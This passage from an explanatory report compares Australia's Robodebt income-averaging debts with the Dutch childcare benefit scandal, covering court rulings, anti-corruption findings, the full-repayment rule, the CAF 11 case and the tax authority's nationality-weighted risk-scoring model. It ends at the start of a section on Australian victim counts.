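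By early 2017, ministers had more information about the scheme than the description they had approved in 2015. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, then the Minister for Human Services, knew that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices, including some based on averaging. It found he also knew that many people had not entered any information and that their debts were likely to be wrong. The government revised the scheme but continued it.

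### Why a test case took until 2019

A Federal Court ruling on the legal basis for averaging would have mattered for every averaged debt, but to get one, a recipient needed an unresolved dispute and a way to pay for the case. The average debt in the department's 2015 trial was about A$2,500, far less than a Federal Court case can cost, and the court can order the losing side to pay the winner's costs. An appeal to the tribunal was free, so a recipient with a strong case would sensibly go there first. If they won, they had no dispute left to take to court.

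The department could also end a dispute over a debt by recalculating it. Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne nurse, brought the first test case in February 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department reduced her debt to zero, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then brought Deanna Amato's case. The department recalculated her debt too, but it had already taken her tax refund, so the court still had her claim for interest on that money to decide.

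By November 2019 the government had conceded. It announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone, and on 27 November Justice Davies made the orders in *Amato v Commonwealth* with the consent of both sides.

Because entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, the law required anyone deciding that a debt existed to have evidence about those fortnights. Averaging the tax data adds no information about when the person earned the money. Unless something else indicated that Amato's pay had been steady, the department had no "probative" evidence, meaning evidence capable of proving the debt.

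In administrative law, a decision made without such evidence is "irrational", meaning it has no logical basis, whatever the official's state of mind. Carney identifies the reversed burden of proof as part of the same illegality. A recipient's failure to respond did not make the averaged income evidence of a debt. The explanation officials gave the Ombudsman in 2018, that they had used the best evidence available, also fails because the best available evidence may still not prove anything.

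Under this argument, a debt based only on average earnings was invalid even if the amount was about right. Many tribunal members had instead asked whether one person's debt was accurate, and the department could treat a finding against it as a problem with that person's file.

### Operation Myrtleford

The Royal Commission referred five senior officials and Morrison, who had since been prime minister, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In April 2024, the agency decided to take no action. After complaints, the official who oversees the agency found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and recommended an investigation. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led it, and the agency published her report on 11 March 2026.

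| Person | Main findings of the Royal Commission | Serious corrupt conduct, according to Kilgour |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew of the averaging and the legal problem and did nothing to inform Cabinet | Yes, for misleading Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Yes, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 |
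| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet and kept information from the Ombudsman | No |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Did not follow up a warning that the law had to change | No |

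Kilgour did not find that Withnell had intended to mislead Cabinet. She thought his colleagues might have persuaded him by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no legislation. She blamed his conduct partly on the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law and on an unrealistic timetable. Wilson had accepted assurances in 2015 that Human Services would not use averaging. When she learned otherwise, she defended the scheme to the Ombudsman and did not tell him what had happened.

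Kilgour agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but distinguished serious maladministration from corruption, which under the agency's Act involves matters such as dishonesty or a breach of public trust. One allegation against Campbell was that she had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a report on the scheme, so that the Ombudsman would not see it. The agency asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, and PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded it.

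Kilgour and the Royal Commission disagreed most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he understood in February 2015 that averaging required new legislation, and that he should have noticed in March that the submission no longer mentioned this. Kilgour considered it improbable that a minister dealing with 51 proposals would have seen the inconsistency, and accepted that he was entitled to rely on the checklist. Officials also told her that he had never asked them to avoid legislation. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison blamed officials for withholding the advice that the scheme needed legislation. Kilgour's explanation is plausible for a busy minister, but it means that the approval of a scheme affecting hundreds of thousands of people depended on a checklist nobody had verified.

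The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, although Kilgour wrote that a referral would have been appropriate with enough admissible evidence. Witnesses must answer the commission's questions, but a criminal court cannot use their answers against them. This rule covered Withnell's admissions about the wording of the proposal and Wilson's admission that she had probably removed the 2014 advice from the first reply to the Ombudsman. Without these admissions, according to the commission, a jury could reasonably doubt what each had known and done.

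ACOSS (2026), the national body for welfare organisations, called the outcome devastating for victims and their families. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, also criticised the lack of public hearings. The NACC may hold public hearings only in exceptional circumstances, and Kilgour thought they might prejudice a prosecution or unfairly damage reputations. In *The case for abolishing the NACC*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) told a parliamentary inquiry that the agency, as it interprets its Act, can do little about misconduct by politicians and senior officials.

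To prevent a repeat, Kilgour suggested that no such budget measure should reach the cabinet committee without an independent lawyer's written opinion that it complies with the law. She made no formal recommendation, because the government had already adopted the Royal Commission's proposals for the budget process. She thought competent advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt in 2015 or forced the government to change the law first. But the lawyer would have needed to know what the software was going to do. A lawyer who saw only the final submission, with its assurance that the assessment of income would not change, could honestly have approved it.

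## How small errors led Dutch parents to owe whole years of childcare benefit

Dutch judges considered the full-repayment rule much earlier than Australian courts ruled on income averaging, which they did only after the government had conceded the point. From 2011, the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the rule in one appeal after another until it reversed its position in October 2019. It later examined how this had happened in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases", 2021).

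### The law and the authority's reading of it

The Childcare Act of 2004 did not say what should happen if parents paid only part of their childcare bill, or could prove they had paid only part of it. The tax authority decided that such parents were entitled to nothing for that year, so it treated everything it had paid them in advance as an overpayment.

A separate law, the General Income-Dependent Schemes Act, covers recovery. Under its Article 26, when the authority revises a benefit and an overpayment results, the recipient owes that amount "in its entirety". This rule did most of its damage when the authority cut a benefit to zero, because parents then owed the whole year's benefit. If the authority had cut the benefit by 4 per cent, they would have owed only that 4 per cent.

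Parents could underpay by honest mistake. The Leiden legal scholars Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) discuss a case in which a father received the invoice for June 2014 before that month's benefit had arrived. When the benefit came, he transferred exactly that amount, €1,037, to the daycare centre and forgot to add his own share of €512.30. The centre's billing system did not alert him. He paid the rest in July 2017, but the Council did not decide until July 2019 that this payment could still count for 2014.

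The authority also reclaimed whole years of benefit over paperwork mistakes. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written answers from the second parliamentary investigation to the lower house of parliament, gives examples including a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate, a child's missing address and a parent's missing signature.

### A worked example

Suppose a parent receives €10,000 towards €12,000 of childcare costs and can prove payments of €11,500. The benefit covers five-sixths of the costs.

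| | Proportional reading | Full-repayment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proven costs | €11,500 | €11,500 |
| Entitlement | €9,583 (five-sixths of €11,500) | €0 |
| Benefit already paid | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Amount to repay | €417 | €10,000 |

The proportional column uses the method that the government adopted after the Council changed its position. The finance ministry decree *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2019) sets out this method. In its example, a parent who qualifies for 90 per cent of a €10,000 bill but pays only €9,500 of it has to repay €450.

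Under the full-repayment rule, the parent in the table owes €10,000, which is 24 times as much as under the proportional reading. The size of the gap makes no difference, since a parent who could prove nothing would owe the same amount. So it is wrong to describe these decisions as individually modest, because a small error led to a large debt.

According to figures the Raad van State cites, parents had average childcare costs of €6,500 in 2019. The benefit covered €4,700, which left them to pay about €150 a month. Under the old rule, a parent who missed one of those payments could have lost the whole €4,700, rather than the roughly €108 they would have lost under a proportional calculation. Because checks came so late, the authority often demanded several years' benefit at once, which could total tens of thousands of euros.

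### How large the errors were in court

The best-known case concerns a parent who failed to account for only €190 and had to repay thousands of euros. It was an extreme one. The Raad van State lists the sums involved in a number of its rulings, including these:

| Ruling | Benefit year | Sum to account for | Unproved | Share unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 2008 | €60,000 | €58,400 | 97% |
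| June 2016 | 2013 | €16,561 | €3,101 | 19% |
| August 2016 | 2014 | €34,500 | €10,001 | 29% |
| October 2017 | 2013 | €16,142 | €7,292 | 45% |
| January 2018 | 2012 | €17,061 | €190 | 1% |

The full list has twelve entries, eight of them picked at random from cases where parents could account for part of the money. In those eight, the unproved share runs from 14 to 80 per cent, with a median of about 42. Many parents who reached the highest court therefore lacked proof for a large part of the year's costs, and would have owed a substantial sum under any reading of the law. These cases may not be typical of all the debts, and a parent without a receipt may still have paid. But for a family with 42 per cent of its costs unproved, the full-repayment rule more than doubled the debt.

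### Why the Council upheld the rule

The rule seemed reasonable in the first cases. Until 2012 the authority usually paid the benefit to parents, who had to pass it on to the childminder, and many kept no records. Some had given their government login to people who applied in their name. In the early rulings of 2011 and 2012, parents could prove no payments or almost none. The Raad van State still considers full repayment appropriate where they could prove nothing. District court judges had similar memories of the period, and some had seen strong signs of deliberate abuse.

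The Council's judges relied on how the provisions fitted together. Parents had to account for the money, contribute to the costs and have a valid contract with the childminder. Parliament had also deliberately left out a hardship clause, which the judges treated as a reason to be strict. Years earlier, before the law passed, the Council's own advisory division had warned that benefits handled on such a mass scale needed one. The government ignored the advice, and the lower house voted down amendments that would have added one.

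From late 2012, the Council applied the rule to parents who had proved only part of their costs. The authority argued that if it reclaimed only the unpaid contribution, parents would have no financial reason to pay it, because checks were limited and they were unlikely to be caught.

This argument has some merit. Suppose the parent in the example pays only the €10,000 covered by the benefit, and the childcare provider quietly waives the remaining €2,000. A proportional calculation reclaims €1,667, so even when caught, the parent is €333 better off than if they had paid the full fee. But a fine for parents who did this deliberately would have removed that advantage, whereas the full-repayment rule imposed the same penalty on someone who had forgotten one transfer.

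The mistakes became smaller over time. In 2012 the authority began paying most benefits directly to childcare providers, so parents had to prove little more than their own contribution. From 2015 the Council increasingly saw cases in which only part of that contribution was missing, but it still applied the rule it had accepted for cases where parents could prove nothing.

### Why the change took until 2019

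The Rotterdam district court was already applying a proportional approach in some cases and wrote to the Council about it. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014. The Council never answered the letter, and its rulings did not address Rotterdam's arguments.

Judges and lawyers at the Council debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some later said that colleagues had stressed the need for consistent rulings so strongly that it was hard to object to the result in a particular case. In what it calls a legal trap of its own making, the Council also felt bound by its earlier interpretation, which left no room to weigh whether a debt was proportionate.

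Instead of changing the rule, the Council took smaller steps. In June 2016 it limited recovery to the past five years and told the authority to ignore rounding differences. From 2015 it also steered about a hundred cases towards settlements, roughly a tenth of those in which the authority had set the benefit at zero. The settlements helped the parents concerned, but the Council now believes that they also kept it from changing the rule. Nobody registered them, and the district courts did not know about them. The Australian department had similarly conceded individual cases and continued to use averaging, though the Dutch judges had better intentions.

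Between 2008 and 2020, more than sixty judges issued 1,591 rulings in the Council's childcare benefit cases. About 1,000 of these rulings concerned benefits set at zero. Parents had to challenge each decision separately, and a family could receive several decisions for each year. Many parents had no lawyer, and the courts dismissed many appeals without hearing them because the parent had missed a deadline or had not paid a fee.

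On 23 October 2019 the Council reinterpreted both laws, ruling that the authority had to consider proportionality both when it determined a benefit and when it reclaimed one. One of the two rulings concerned a mother of five on a minimum income, who owed €34,566 for 2010. Two people at her childminding agency had applied in her name, and the money had gone to the agency's account. A criminal court had convicted them of offences connected with false applications, including hers. The authority still maintained that an applicant was responsible for the application, whoever filled it in. It had taken until 2017 to reject her objection to a 2011 decision.

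Legal scholars still disagree about whether the law ever required the old rule. Drahmann and Jongkind welcomed the result, but the reasoning surprised them, since the most natural reading of "in its entirety" is that the person repays everything. Most legal scholars who have since written on the question reject the Council's old interpretation, although its reading of Article 26 has more support than its reading of the Childcare Act. The weaker support for its reading of the Childcare Act matters more, because that Act determined whether a parent with a small gap had any entitlement.

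In *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* the Council apologised and accepted that it could and should have changed course earlier. But the Council had carried out the investigation itself. The outside committee that supervised the work could not tell how hard the interviewers had pressed, and thought the interviews did not clearly show whether the Council's culture had contributed.

People who could have rejected the full-repayment rule reviewed it early, which did not happen with Robodebt's income averaging. They approved the rule after seeing mostly the cases in which it did the least harm.

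### "Intent or gross negligence"

The judges saw little of what happened after their rulings, because civil courts handled disputes over debt collection. When the judges asked about the consequences for parents, the authority's representatives always replied that a payment plan was available. A family would pay 24 affordable monthly instalments, and the authority would not collect the rest. According to the Raad van State, this persuaded its judges that the effects were manageable.

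Parents could not have such a plan if the authority attributed the debt to their "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet of grove schuld*). A parent who owed €10,000 and could afford €50 a month would have paid €1,200 under a two-year plan. If the authority applied this label, the same parent owed the full €10,000, which came to about €417 a month if they had to repay it in two years.

The exception affected many people. The Venice Commission put the number with this label at 25,000 to 35,000. From 2015 the Council required strong grounds for the label in cases that reached it, but this didn't help parents who never appealed. Even families with a repayment plan could face forced collection, because the authority left out some of their other debts when it calculated what they could afford.

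### CAF 11

The authority had a special team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), for pursuing the organisers of fraud. Its eleventh investigation concerned parents who used Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), by the National Ombudsman's investigators van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), gives the fullest account of what followed.

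The authority had received tips about possible abuse in 2012 and 2013. In November 2013 inspectors made unannounced visits to twenty childminders and reported that many had missing or apparently incorrect timesheets. They advised the authority to invite each parent to bring in evidence. In May 2014 inspectors examined the agency's records and had many questions about them as well. Neither inspection established that any parent had received money wrongly.

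The agency had no chance to answer these suspicions at the time. Its director received the report of the May 2014 inspection in December 2016 and disputed it. A lawyer for some of the parents had seen reports on seven of the childminder visits, and none recorded a shortcoming. The MP Pieter Omtzigt later told the Tweede Kamer that the original tips dated from 2011 and that the problems behind them had ended by 2013.

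By law, the authority should have asked parents for evidence, reminded them if necessary, and suspended payments only on a concrete suspicion. It could end the benefit once it had established that a parent was not entitled to it. In 2014 it began with the last step:

- 9 July: The authority entered 1 September in its computer system as the end date for the benefits of about 232 families.
- 15 July: It wrote to tell parents that they would receive no more benefit for 2014. The letter did not mention their right to object.
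- 21 July: It asked them for evidence. Many were abroad on holiday.
- 21 August: It confirmed the decision for nearly all of them. The payment due the day before had already failed to arrive.
- 20 October: It told parents that they had no right to benefit for any part of 2014.
- 21 November: It made this decision formal and demanded the money back. Many families also had to repay their benefit for 2012, 2013 or both.

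The October letter shows how the full-repayment rule made matters worse. Most families could not pay for childcare without the benefit, so they fell behind after September. The authority then held that, because they had not paid the whole year's costs, they had also lost their entitlement for January to August. It had helped cause the missed payments by stopping the benefit too early, and it reclaimed the whole year's benefit because of them.

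Parents who brought documents to a tax office fared no better. One employee noted that a couple's papers looked correct and asked colleagues to ring them if anything was missing. The authority gave none of the parents a second chance to supply documents, and didn't specify in its letters which ones it still wanted. Parents filed 390 objections, and the authority missed the legal deadline for 41 per cent of them, by an average of eighteen months.

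The authority told the Ombudsman that about €2.4 million a year was at stake and that stopping early had kept later debts from growing. It had not asked for evidence first because it wanted to prevent parents from "creating" it. The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, rejected this reason because someone could forge a document at any stage. The inspections had covered the files of only 20 to 30 parents, but van den Berg and colleagues concluded that by stopping payments to all 232 parents, the authority had in effect declared them all guilty.

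In March 2017 the Council of State ruled for one of the parents. It found that the authority had acted carelessly and broken the rules on suspending payments, and that the parent was entitled to benefit for January to August. In an August 2017 report, the Ombudsman recommended an apology and some form of redress. In November 2019 the advisory committee on benefits, led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner, found institutional bias against the CAF 11 parents. A month later the government told the Tweede Kamer that the committee also supported a proportional calculation of the benefit.

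### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, gave a similar warning shortly after the Council's ruling of March 2017. She wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards the CAF 11 parents and advised it to compensate them. The consultancy PwC later reconstructed what happened to the memo, and the Raad van State states in a footnote that the tax authority ultimately did nothing with it.

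The authority's conduct over the next two years fits that finding. It accepted the March ruling and promised the Ombudsman that it would look again at the 2014 cases. But when he recommended an apology, officials prepared a note for the responsible minister on the legal consequences of apologising (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers*, 2017). In April 2019 the authority was still fighting a CAF 11 parent in the Council of State. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the authority had relied on a payment difference of €115 to refuse benefit for the whole of 2013.

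The parent won. In answers to parliamentary questions, the government correctly told the Tweede Kamer (2019) that such cases could be legally complicated and that the district court had sided with the authority on both years in dispute. A court ruling supported Palmen, the authority's own lawyer, in her criticism of how it had stopped the payments. But the case law still largely supported the rule that a small shortfall meant repaying the full amount, which protected the authority from her criticism on that point.

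### The political pressure for a hard line

Officials and judges had reason to believe the public wanted them to be strict. Dishonest childminding agencies had exploited the system of advance payments, and the false-address fraud of 2013, known as the "Bulgarian fraud", caused an outcry. MPs repeatedly told the responsible minister that enforcement was too lenient, and a new law against benefit and tax fraud was enacted in December 2013. In 2014 some MPs asked for an investigation into the harshness and scale of the recoveries, and for a softer approach, but the house voted this down.

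The second parliamentary investigation found that MPs and journalists had both driven the tougher policy. According to the House of Representatives of the States General, it also found that departments had included money recovered from wrongly paid benefits in their budget plans, which gave them a reason to look for more fraud, even where none existed.

This pressure explains why few people wanted to soften the rule after 2013, but not why the authority adopted it in 2009. In *Tussen wet en recht*, van Ettekoven, the president of the Council's judicial division, attributes the Council's acceptance of the rule in 2011 to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. He also admits that the Council stayed in this "strict groove" for a long time. The abuse was real, but the rule was a poor way of dealing with it. In the case of the mother of five, the authority pursued the victim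 for money the criminals had received.

### What people decided and what software did

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Adopting the full-repayment rule | Officials |
| Upholding it on appeal | Judges |
| Suspecting the parents at Dadim | The CAF team, using tips and inspections |
| Stopping the benefit of all 232 families | Officials decided, and the payment system applied the end date |
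| Checking the parents' documents | Officials |
| Refusing new applications from 1 September 2014 | Software |
| Applying the label of intent or gross negligence | Officials |
| Deciding objections | Officials, usually without a hearing |
| Routine payments and recoveries | Largely software |

The refused applications are the clearest example of harm from the software itself. Parents could protect their benefit for the rest of 2014 only by applying again from 1 September. The system rejected that date because it was already on file as the end date of the old benefit. The authority said that an application from 2 September would have worked and that staff assessed such applications by hand, but it deliberately did not tell parents this and instructed employees to promise callers nothing.

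The other harmful steps in CAF 11 needed very little technology, although software made it easy to cut off 232 families on the same day.

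## How the Dutch risk-scoring model chose whom to check

The CAF team found its suspects through tips and inspections. For routine new applications and changes, the Dutch tax authority relied on its risk-scoring model. The fullest official description of the model is Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from Alexandra van Huffelen, then the state secretary responsible for benefits. She wrote it after MPs demanded to see the model. She explained that the ministry could not turn the software into readable documents, so she attached more than seventy working papers, which she could not promise were complete.

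### A monthly ranking

The authority used the model for childcare and housing benefits from April 2013 to November 2019. Once a month, its main computer system drafted decisions on how much to pay, and the model gave each draft a score between 0 and 1 before the authority issued it. Officials examined the drafts with the highest scores. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

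Accounts differ on how many files went to officials. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model for its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. A member of staff told its investigators that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The tax authority had told the National Ombudsman that it checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below that. Van Huffelen wrote that the number depended on how many staff were available. These accounts may describe different periods. If the figure of 100 is right, the group was tiny compared with the roughly 583,000 households that received childcare benefit.

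The authority ran the model only while it was paying the benefit in advance, not at final settlement. It wanted to catch mistakes before they grew into large overpayments, a sensible aim in a system that often discovered errors years later. But van Huffelen conceded that the checks often led to large repayment demands, because the full-repayment rule applied even to small errors.

Selection for a check also delayed payment. New applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment, which could put them in financial difficulty. People who already received the benefit kept getting their old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested. Their delay was milder than the suspension of payments that Amnesty International describes.

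### What raised the score

Staff built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had already checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. They tested possible indicators and kept those that helped distinguish the two groups. The model then calculated a cut-off and a weight for each indicator. For example, if errors were more common when the childcare was far from home, the model might raise the score for distances above 10 kilometres. Features that were more common in correct applications lowered the score.

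Staff regularly retrained the model on new examples, including applications that the model had selected. Each training produced a scorecard with the current indicators and their points. The few dozen indicators included the type of childcare, income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner.

A small parental contribution often added a lot to the score, because officials had found more errors among parents who paid little themselves. The poorest families pay the smallest share of childcare costs, so this indicator came close to measuring low income. The model also used benefit debts, and a parent had such a debt if the authority wrongly reclaimed a year's benefit. If debts raised the score, which seems likely, that mistake made another check more probable.

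The model also used whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. Everyone without Dutch nationality got a higher score, whatever their country. Staff had included this indicator partly because of the "Bulgarian fraud" of 2013 and partly because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator that year. After hearing the authority's explanation, he accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in practice.

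According to the authority's director of benefits, nationality alone could not produce a high score. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers on nationality were nine points apart, but that gap does not show how much nationality mattered without the points for the other indicators. Staff removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors.

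In late 2019 the authority told an advisory committee which applicants had the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit. People in cities, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented. So were parents with several children in care, many hours of care, or childcare far from home. Van Huffelen said this was partly because families on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but she could not rule out bias. Removing nationality would probably not have changed this profile much, since the model also scored income, household type and number of children.

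### What the official saw

The officials who checked these applications did not know an application's score or why it had been selected. They compared each application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong.

Hiding the score from officials can be defended, because an official who sees 0.95 may expect to find a mistake and so check the application less fairly. Hiding the reason a file was selected is harder to defend. If the model selected a file because the daycare centre is 15 kilometres from the family's home, an official who knew this could see that the parent works next door to the centre and close the case. Without the reason, the official has to search the whole application for anything that might be wrong and cannot tell the parent what is in doubt. This may partly explain why Amnesty International found that parents who asked what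 was incorrect or missing often got no answer.

Officials who never saw why the model chose a file also had little chance of noticing that it was choosing badly. If file after file had listed "not a Dutch national" as a reason, somebody might have objected.

The checks also created errors. Officials wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or the authority failed to record them properly. They were checking whether each application met the rules, so even a careful official could do little for a parent whose problem was the full-repayment rule. Because an official was involved, the regulator did not assess the model under the European restrictions on fully automated decisions.

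The authority regularly evaluated how well the software worked and what it yielded, but van Huffelen admitted that it had not reflected enough on the model's purpose and overall results. It began to do so in 2018 but did it properly only in late 2019, for the advisory committee. By then it was taking the model out of use because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. Management shut it down for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law. The authority finished the model's privacy impact assessment eight months later, in March 2021.

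The authority designed the planned successor differently, so that officials would know why they had received a file and would tell the applicant. The new model looked for fixed signs of confusion, such as three rent changes in quick succession, and had no variable weights. Its developers also decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. In September 2021 the authority decided to try the model on 500 housing benefit applications.

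### How past checks can steer later ones

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, and shows one way in which old examples can mislead.

Groups A and B each contain 5,000 applications, and 10 per cent of the applications in each group are wrong. Before the model exists, officials follow up tips about 100 applications in group A and find 30 errors. They also check 100 applications in group B at random and find 10. The model assigns the next 100 checks to the group with the higher share of errors among the applications checked so far. Officials now choose at random within that group, so they find 10 errors in each round. They add each round's results to the data before the model chooses again.

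| | Checks in A so far | Errors found in A | Recorded error rate, A | Recorded error rate, B | Next 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 100 | 30 | 30% | 10% | Group A |
| After 1 round | 200 | 40 | 20% | 10% | Group A |
| After 2 rounds | 300 | 50 | 16.7% | 10% | Group A |
| After 5 rounds | 600 | 80 | 13.3% | 10% | Group A |
| After 10 rounds | 1,100 | 130 | 11.8% | 10% | Group A |

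After ten rounds, officials have made 1,000 more checks in group A and none in group B, where 490 errors remain undiscovered. The recorded error rate for A keeps falling but stays above 10 per cent because the 30 errors from the original tips remain in the data. This happens even though every new check is accurate, and it doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced.

The Dutch model used many indicators at once, and two things may have weakened the effect. Staff also checked some applications at random, which can reveal the error rate in groups that the model would not otherwise select, though van Huffelen did not say how many they checked this way. The nationality indicator also lost influence over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality.

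Amnesty International argues that governments using past social data to predict fraud "inevitably" target historically marginalised groups. The history of the nationality indicator suggests that retraining can sometimes correct an indicator, but here it took five years, during which applicants without Dutch nationality were more likely to be checked. Random checks also don't correct wrong labels. If an official recorded an application as incorrect because the authority had lost a document, retraining would have treated it as a genuine error.

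### The regulator's findings and fines

The regulator began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of benefits conceded that the statement about second nationality was incorrect and the one about selection was incomplete.

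Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three violations of data protection law:

- The tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities, which were irrelevant to their benefits. In May 2018 its system listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality, although not all of them were Dutch or had applied for childcare benefit.
- It had used nationality in the risk-scoring model. Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because applicants who are not Dutch must be living in the country lawfully. But the model treated a German registered with a Dutch municipality in the same way as someone without a residence permit. An indicator of lawful residence would have been more accurate and less intrusive.
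- It had used nationality to look for organised fraud. In 2014, following a fraud tip, it requested data on 6,047 applicants in a search for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied since the start of 2013. Its own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse.

The regulator also judged the second and third practices discriminatory. It could confirm the use of nationality in the model only from March 2016, because the tax authority had not documented the model's earlier training, though the authority itself dates the indicator to 2013. In another practice, an official ordered monthly counts of applications by nationality in July 2013. The employee concerned later deleted the results, citing data protection rules, so the regulator couldn't establish whether the counts had been monthly or what officials had done with them.

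In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for these violations, as Nextens reported. In April 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), where staff across the authority recorded suspicions of fraud. The FSV listed about 270,000 people, many of whom had nothing to do with childcare benefit, so this figure is not a count of the scandal's victims. In May 2022 the state secretary acknowledged that the authority's use of the FSV involved forms of institutional racism.

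### Nationality, race and the Institute's rulings

The regulator found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination. The tax authority held no data on race, and the regulator could not show that officials had meant to distinguish people by ethnic origin or could have foreseen that effect.

Amnesty International went further in *Xenophobic Machines* and called the use of the indicator racial profiling. It argued that scoring people by nationality implied a link between ethnicity and crime. It wanted the government to compensate parents whom the model had selected partly because of their nationality, and to ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions that affect people's rights. Amnesty and the regulator largely agreed on what the model had done, but differed on how closely nationality and ethnicity are connected.

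After dozens of parents complained to it of discrimination, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) used the tax authority's data for 2014 and 2018 to test whether people of foreign origin were more likely to face the hard line against fraud. It published the results in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). According to Nextens, parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be regarded as potential fraudsters. The study covered the authority's working methods in general, so this ratio does not measure the effect of the risk-scoring model.

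The study found a statistical pattern that, under equal treatment law, creates a presumption of discrimination in individual cases. When parents complained, the authority now had to prove that it had not discriminated against them.

By the end of 2025 the Institute had issued 31 rulings. It found indirect discrimination in 27 cases, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three. Direct discrimination means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice particularly affects one group without sufficient justification. An example in the Institute's study is an Italian minimum height for firefighters, which mainly excluded women. In some of the benefit cases the authority lost because it could not show that less drastic methods would have failed.

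These rulings are strong evidence that the hard line as a whole discriminated. They are little help in estimating how often the model did, because they cover only parents who chose to complain, and the Institute judged corrections and recoveries regardless of what had prompted the check.

### How many of the harmed parents the model selected

There is no reliable figure for the share of harmed parents whom the model had selected. Van Huffelen's letter does not include one, and the authority also reached parents through CAF investigations, other fraud tips and ordinary settlement.

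If officials received 100 childcare files in each of the 79 months from April 2013 to October 2019, they received 7,900 in total. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that the recovery operation had recognised 43,753 parents as harmed by the end of 2025. Even if all 7,900 files had belonged to different parents who were later recognised, they would make up 18 per cent of those recognised. This is a reason to doubt that the model selected most of these parents, but the calculation is too rough to serve as an estimate, because the figure of 100 comes from one employee and the authority may have checked more files in some months.

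Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of people to the model. Some evidence fits this view. Van Huffelen wrote that the groups with the highest scores were also clearly present among the parents in the recovery operation. According to College voor de Rechten van de Mens, Statistics Netherlands found that almost half of the recognised parents were born abroad. However, other causes could have produced the same pattern. Poorer families received larger benefits, so they had more to repay under the full-repayment rule, and officials also used nationality in fraud investigations that did not depend on the model.

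The full report that Amnesty International published with that statement is more cautious, calling the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. The full-repayment rule predated the model, and final settlement did not involve it. The label that barred parents from a payment plan, "intent or gross negligence", often came from another crude rule. Officials applied the label by default to parents they had already marked as fraudsters if those parents had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. The 2024 inquiry also treated the use of data as one of six main failings. Unsubstantiated risk scores "exacerbated" the harm, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' summary.

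Judging by the numbers, the model was probably secondary, but it still affected which parents were exposed to the full-repayment rule. For at least two and a half years, and probably for more than five, a parent without Dutch nationality was more likely to be checked than a Dutch parent who had made the same small mistake.

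## How many people were harmed and what repair has required

The 43,753 recognised parents applied to the Dutch recovery operation, which accepted them as harmed. This count excludes parents who never applied and may include thousands who suffered no injustice. The Australian totals come from the department's debt records, so they don't depend on applications, but they vary with the kind of debt included.

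### The Australian counts

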